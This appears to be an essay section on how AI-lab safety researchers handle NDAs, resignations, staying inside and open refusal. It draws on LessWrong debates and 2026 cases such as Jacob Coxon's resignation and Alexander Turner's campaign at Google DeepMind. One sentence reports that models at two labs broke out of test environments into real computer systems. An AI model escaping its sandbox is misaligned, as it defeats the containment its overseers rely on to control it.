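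Habryka then narrowed his claim, objecting only to agreements that hide their own existence or are so broad that the signer can hardly discuss the company at all. Agreements that protect specific information seemed fine to him. But he added that people bound by NDAs often find the legal limits so unclear that they share almost nothing, even without a non-disparagement clause. By the end the two men agreed about secret non-disparagement agreements but still disagreed about how much ordinary NDAs discourage discussion in practice.

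Shlegeris's rule is better because it applies only where someone's silence could mislead people who rely on it. It is also less demanding than a duty to publish, since a person can meet it by refusing to be paid for silence and then never criticising anyone. Habryka's answer about the money has a weakness, because refusing to sign makes a person eligible for leading roles only if employers turn away those who signed, and aysja's list included several people in senior policy jobs who might have signed. The refusal turned out to be worth more than either man had counted, because it helped expose the contract and so free hundreds of others from it.

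### The case against a general duty

The pressures that Barnes described in her comment on aysja's post are also objections to the idea that departing staff have a duty to explain why they left. She put confidentiality first. An ordinary NDA covers what employees saw at the lab, so even when a ban on criticism is lifted, they can share their opinions but not the evidence for them. This probably explains some of the vagueness in resignation letters, though not all of it, since Leike described his team's shortage of computing power in general terms and Robinson could build on a break-in that was already public.

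Labs can also punish a critic informally. Besides ending a collaboration, Barnes listed enforcing confidentiality more strictly against the critic, firing the critic's former colleagues, and lying to other employees about how the critic behaved. The risk to former colleagues is a serious objection to a duty to explain one's departure, because even people willing to face retaliation themselves have no right to accept it on behalf of friends who still work at the lab.

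Staying neutral can also be part of a leaver's next job. Barnes wanted a reputation for honouring what she had signed because testing organisations like METR need labs to trust them with confidential information. Hilton made a related point about government and safety jobs, where openly criticising a company can make an official look partisan. Someone replied that such people may rightly keep quiet most of the time, but that an undisclosed personal incentive to stay silent is a big deal when they feel compelled to speak.

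Anyone who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement faced a large legal risk, because it made them liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, with no upper limit. A lawyer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the agreement was probably unenforceable, because departing employees already owned their vested units and OpenAI had offered nothing new in return for their silence. But the lawyer had not seen the contracts, was not licensed in California, and warned that a mutual promise not to disparage might make the agreement enforceable. Miller argued that breaking an NDA could make extinction more likely, since a lawsuit would take time and money that Leike could otherwise spend on preventing it.

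Some departing staff have nothing specific to report. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, concluded that OpenAI's safety staff had left because they were uneasy about how the company worked, not because of a secret, dangerous breakthrough. One insider told Vox that trust had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". A commenter told Kokotajlo that they appreciated his not speaking out forcefully before he had something to say that warranted it.

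A duty to warn is also weaker if nobody acts on warnings. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mocked the belief that governments would surely step in once researchers began quitting in public. Platformer described a familiar pattern at technology companies, in which the company gradually defunds a safety team, the team's members speak out, and the company then disbands it and declares its work everyone's responsibility.

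Together these objections defeat a duty to publish everything, but they are much weaker against a duty to say, in a sentence, whether concerns about the company's conduct contributed to the decision to leave. Kokotajlo did this without revealing a secret or citing any incident. A former employee under a non-disparagement agreement cannot safely do the same, and one whose friends would suffer for it has a fair excuse. There is a fairly strong case that a prominent safety researcher with neither problem owes the public that sentence. Sharma's letter does not provide it, because readers cannot tell whether he was criticising Anthropic's safety work or describing a personal change of direction.

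### Proposals to protect leavers

Jelle Donders suggested guaranteeing the legal fees of any safety researcher who broke an NDA with OpenAI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that damages might be a bigger problem than fees, since they could exceed everything most people own. The commenter wondered about an organisation that would support such researchers after they went bankrupt, and saw little morally wrong with it. But promising the money beforehand might let the AI company sue the organisation for interfering with its contracts, so the commenter thought it would be safer to pay afterwards, through a well-written trust. That does little for researchers, who have to decide whether to break the NDA before anyone has promised them anything. Tristan Wegner worried that labs would become less willing to hire people who openly fear catastrophe.

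Another LessWrong user, simeon_c, had proposed rewarding people who gave up equity as Kokotajlo did. This avoids paying people to break a contract, because they declined to sign one.

A less demanding proposal was for people to list the NDAs they have signed on their LessWrong profiles, with a rough description of what each covers. One user soon did. Another objected that everyone keeps many secrets and that the written promises are often not the important ones. The objector had signed about three NDAs, most of them now irrelevant, but agreed that people should disclose a promise not to share their opinion of an organisation. Someone else noted that even trade secrets can matter, because they may explain why a researcher has surprising views about when AGI will arrive. Listing helps only where the contract permits it, and the agreements readers would most want to know about have gag clauses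 that forbid listing them.

Barnes wanted labs to protect employees who report safety concerns, even if their reports disclose confidential information. She also liked Christiano's idea that a lab could mark certain public statements as open to challenge and let employees attach anonymous, public corrections. She thought this would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability. Under such a scheme, a member of Leike's team could have attached a correction to OpenAI's promise of computing power while still working there.

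In the June 2024 letter, Hilton and colleagues made a broader request, that current and former employees stay free to take their concerns to the public for as long as companies lacked an adequate process for hearing them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. A researcher who watches a company neglect its own safety plan, for example, may have no crime to report. Mowshowitz covered the letter in *OpenAI #8*, alongside Aschenbrenner's account of how OpenAI had fired him, and said it called for a way for employees to act if labs were endangering safety. If companies granted the request, departing employees would lose one of their best excuses for staying silent.

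Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. Seven of the 13 signers gave their names, and of those only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a leading lab. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Open criticism had become more common by the autumn of 2026, but around the time Robinson left, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no link between those dismissals and his resignation. But employees who want to warn the public under their own names still have reason to resign first.

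## Does staying inside do more good than leaving in public?

Resigning makes it easier to criticise a lab, but it ends whatever influence the person had inside it. After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether the careers charity 80,000 Hours should still recommend jobs there. Another reader guessed that even if OpenAI had gone "somewhat off the rails", people should want more safety-conscious staff there rather than fewer. Someone replied that those who left must have considered this, which made their decision to quit anyway "quite alarming".

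### The replacement argument

The case for staying usually rests on who would replace the people who quit. A reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a LessWrong post that begged lab staff to quit, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% but still thought they should stay, because their replacements would probably be almost as good at making models more powerful and care far less about the danger. The reader thought worried employees could do more by staying until enough of them might persuade their bosses to pause.

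Another LessWrong commenter guessed that if shame drives out only researchers who worry about AI, progress slows by 1% and the field's awareness of risk falls by 10%. For example, if a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom fear a catastrophe, and ten of those 100 resign, it loses 1% of its researchers and 10% of its worried ones. If the lab replaces them, it barely slows down.

But this calculation leaves out what the ten people do next. A critic replied that staying should be compared with spending the same effort fighting the company from outside. The critic thought that Kokotajlo, who had risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, did more good by quitting than he could have by staying. The critic also doubted that safety work inside a lab always helps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was supposed to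 make models safer but, in the critic's view, sped up the race a lot. The first commenter accepted the example but argued that if alignment methods also make models more capable, researchers who refuse to work on capabilities cannot do much for alignment either.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suggested that talented people should join Anthropic instead, so that a safer company would win the race. Someone replied that OpenAI had started from very similar reasoning, which seemed to have led it to cut corners. The first reader thought a company in the lead would have less need to cut corners.

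The replacement argument is fairly strong for people who influence how a lab handles risk and would have no audience outside it. It is weaker for people whom outsiders would listen to, and it depends on worried staff being able to change a decision when it matters. It also doesn't justify keeping quiet while working at the lab.

### How many leavers were protesting?

In 2025 LessWrong users disagreed about whether the argument against quitting in protest applied to most departures. One had the impression that only one or two safety staff had quit a leading lab to protest poor safety policies, and that those few had not considered staying viable. Another counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Steven Adler. The first user replied that people often leave because they expect to be more effective elsewhere, so telling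 them not to quit in protest doesn't address their reason for leaving.

A former OpenAI employee then explained that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant factor in their decision to leave, but bad safety policies were not. If policies had been the reason, they said, they would first have checked what security measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections internally. Amodei later gave a similar reason for his own, much quieter exit. The two counts differ mainly in whom they include. One covers people who left in order to protest, and is more useful for judging whether they could have been persuaded to stay. The other covers people who protested as they left, and is more useful for judging what the public learned.

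### Speaking out without leaving

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau proposed a middle course on LessWrong in 2025. Many people who join labs to make AI safer privately think the race is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international ban on building such systems. Bagiński and Buteau wanted them to say so publicly and keep their jobs. They wanted other readers to praise those who did, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and said nothing. Their main reason was that countries will struggle to coordinate on a ban if nobody knows how many experts would support one. They also warned that working at a lab gradually changes people, until all they have left of their original plan is the belief that someone worse would take the job.

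Several employees replied with their views. One who works on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This person regularly said such things inside the company and had not suffered much for it, but did not expect the same at other labs.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, declined to make such a statement. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that publicly calling for one would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. He was less worried about being fired than about senior managers seeing safety researchers as "radical troublemakers". He said company employees generally need permission to appear on a podcast, the press office often insists on the right to edit it, and anyone who causes problems stops getting permission. He admitted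 that his own recent interview might give viewers some wrong ideas about his beliefs, but thought this was an acceptable trade-off.

Nate Soares, who had written a book in favour of a global ban, thought that even 12 respected people speaking up inside one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to ask for every lab to be shut down. The two agreed that low-profile researchers would probably do more by persuading colleagues internally. But a former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had come to share Soares's view. This person remembered being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI, even when roughly indifferent about leaving, and often couldn't find a concrete reason for the fear.

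Staff were readier to speak out than Nanda's guess might suggest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of leading labs called for tools to slow automated AI development in July 2026. This does not refute Nanda's guess, because they asked for much less than a shutdown, and signing with 1,300 others is safer than speaking alone.

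### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Another participant in the 2025 discussion had predicted that if a researcher publicly resigned over the recklessness of the race, the news coverage would make it easier for others to speak. Something close to this happened in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, announced on X that he had left Anthropic and that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

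Nolan dates the post to Monday, 7 September, but Huamani (2026) dates it to Tuesday in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Tuesday is probably right, because the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts the post on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time.

Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic equity after only four months at the company. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That lack of a financial motive makes his criticism of Anthropic more credible. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so outsiders might suspect him of having a motive to criticise its rival, but his post criticised both companies, which counts against that suspicion.

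He offered few specifics. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure to race. Although this is only a prediction, it gives some support to the reader who had warned against sending people to Anthropic to win.

Coxon's colleagues supplied some of what his post lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill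 Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

Hubinger's figure is a personal guess, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that plenty of serious researchers put it far lower. His admission that Anthropic lacks a plan is more useful, because he would know. He could make it with authority only because he still worked there, and he made it because someone else had left. The replacement argument does not account for this combined effect of one person leaving and another staying.

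It is harder to say how much of the attention to Coxon came from his resignation. His post had over 115 million views when Axios interviewed him and 169 million by 13 September. Paddo calculates that this is 28 times as many as Leike's explanation of his resignation from OpenAI received. Yet Leike was far more senior and had a specific complaint about computing power. The difference probably has more to do with the circumstances in 2026 than with anything Coxon wrote. That summer, both companies had announced that their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that people had given much the same warning before.

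Coxon also seems to have prepared the publicity. *The Wall Street Journal* had an article ready, and a LessWrong commenter inferred that he had found a reporter first and timed his post to match. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a web forum post, reproduces a Pirate Wires post citing unnamed sources who said a PR firm was booking his interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with outside organisations. Planning does not make a warning less true, but a researcher who resigns on impulse should not expect the same audience.

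The case is also weak evidence about safety staff. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) notes that Coxon belonged to the pretraining team. Anthropic therefore lost a person who made its models more capable, and the public gained a critic. If Hubinger had resigned instead, Anthropic would have lost the head of its alignment research. There is also little sign that the resignation changed what the company does. According to paddo, Amodei publicly agreed with most of what Coxon had written, but then released a plan for Anthropic to keep building.

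### Making the company fire you

A LessWrong user named Kabir begged lab employees not to resign in protest. Kabir wanted them to openly refuse to do harmful work instead, and let the company decide whether to fire them. If the company as a whole was behaving badly, Kabir said, they should refuse to work at all until it changed, for example by stopping its training runs.

Kabir argued that firing someone for refusing to make AI more powerful would make bigger headlines than a resignation. Managers would also lose the trust of the remaining staff, many of whom joined because the leaders seemed thoughtful and sincere. Managers would therefore prefer to negotiate, and other employees would learn that they could refuse too. By staying, the objector would keep the job from going to someone less courageous. Kabir also argued that refusal would be a stronger signal than resignation, because the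 objector takes a risk every day and may struggle to find another job at a lab.

Habryka replied that the labs "probably just won't fire you". They can give an objector an unimportant post and wait for a mistake that makes dismissal look reasonable. A person who resigns chooses when to leave and how to explain it, and "choosing the context for your own exit is a powerful tool". Kabir's argument supports Habryka's point, because the more a dismissal would embarrass the company, the less likely the company is to fire the objector.

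One OpenAI researcher decided before starting there not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities. The researcher kept to this without attracting headlines and stayed at the company, but credited an easygoing manager, an existing reputation in the field and a different company culture at the time. So selective refusal can work, at least for someone the company wants to keep.

Refusal is also hard for outsiders to verify. They can see that someone has left, but they can't easily tell whether an employee who stays and refuses some tasks is protesting, coasting, or making excuses for keeping a large salary. Safety staff face a particular difficulty because managers seldom ask them to do anything obviously wrong. If they stop working because they object to the company's general direction, the company can truthfully say that it fired them for not doing their jobs.

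Other readers argued that leaving has its own benefits. One said that working at a lab distorts people's judgment more than most of them realise, so they should leave to think clearly. This is plausible but difficult to test, and critics can use it to dismiss anything a current employee says. Another pointed out that former lab staff have the standing to raise money for new organisations and have founded many safety non-profits. Christiano, for example, started his own organisation after leaving OpenAI. An objector who stays in an unimportant post at a lab gives up that opportunity, which Kabir had not taken into account.

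Refusing together might solve some of these problems. Readers of *Do you work at an AI lab?* had earlier suggested a strike or a union. One thought a strike would just get people fired, but the reader who proposed it expected media attention to protect researchers who were expensive to replace. Another warned that a union could still put salaries ahead of safety.

Kabir's plan works best when the person is hard to replace and has a specific task to refuse. In that case, it has an advantage over Coxon's approach even if it fails, because the person can leave and describe a specific assignment they refused.

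### Pressure inside Google DeepMind

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent several months in 2026 trying to persuade Google from inside to refuse as well. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to a few stars it could not replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist.

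Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and helped persuade him to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an oversight body, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. In late April Google signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose". The deal said the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

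Turner resigned and published an account of the campaign, including his own messages and the names of the people he had approached. He had avoided journalists during the campaign. He quoted no private conversations without permission and told readers to discount his descriptions of those conversations because readers could not check them. This is a good model for a loud resignation because he had tried the internal routes first and could say exactly what he had asked for.

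Hassabis has defended staying inside. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure, he concluded that earning Google's trust would give him a say when a safety issue arose. Turner's answer to people who want to stay and steer the company was "What steering?" He asked what Hassabis's influence had produced, given that the deal contained no binding concession to staff with ethical concerns.

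One contract is too little evidence for such a sweeping conclusion. The government was threatening companies that refused, and Google's leaders may have given way on this contract but still listen to staff about how to train and test models. The campaign also had some effect, since *The New York Times* reported that the employees' support for Anthropic had made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on Google. Google had also dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. But Turner lost despite having a detailed proposal, hundreds of supporters and access to senior people, which is a serious concern for anyone who plans to stay in order to influence one crucial decision.

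The table assumes that no gag clause applies. Inside influence is the hardest column to judge, because outsiders rarely hear about decisions an employee quietly improved.

| Choice | Public information | Inside influence | Personal cost | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | Little, unless the employee speaks out as Hubinger did | Continues, but may be small | Usually low; higher for public critics | Hard |
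| Open refusal | Little unless the dispute becomes public | May grow, or end in an unimportant post | Stress, a stalled career, possible dismissal | Hard from outside |
| Quiet exit | Almost none | Mostly ends | Lost salary and unvested equity | Departure easy, reasons hard |
| Loud exit | Potentially a lot, especially with specifics | Mostly ends, though colleagues may respond | As for a quiet exit, plus possible retaliation | Departure easy, claims only with specifics |
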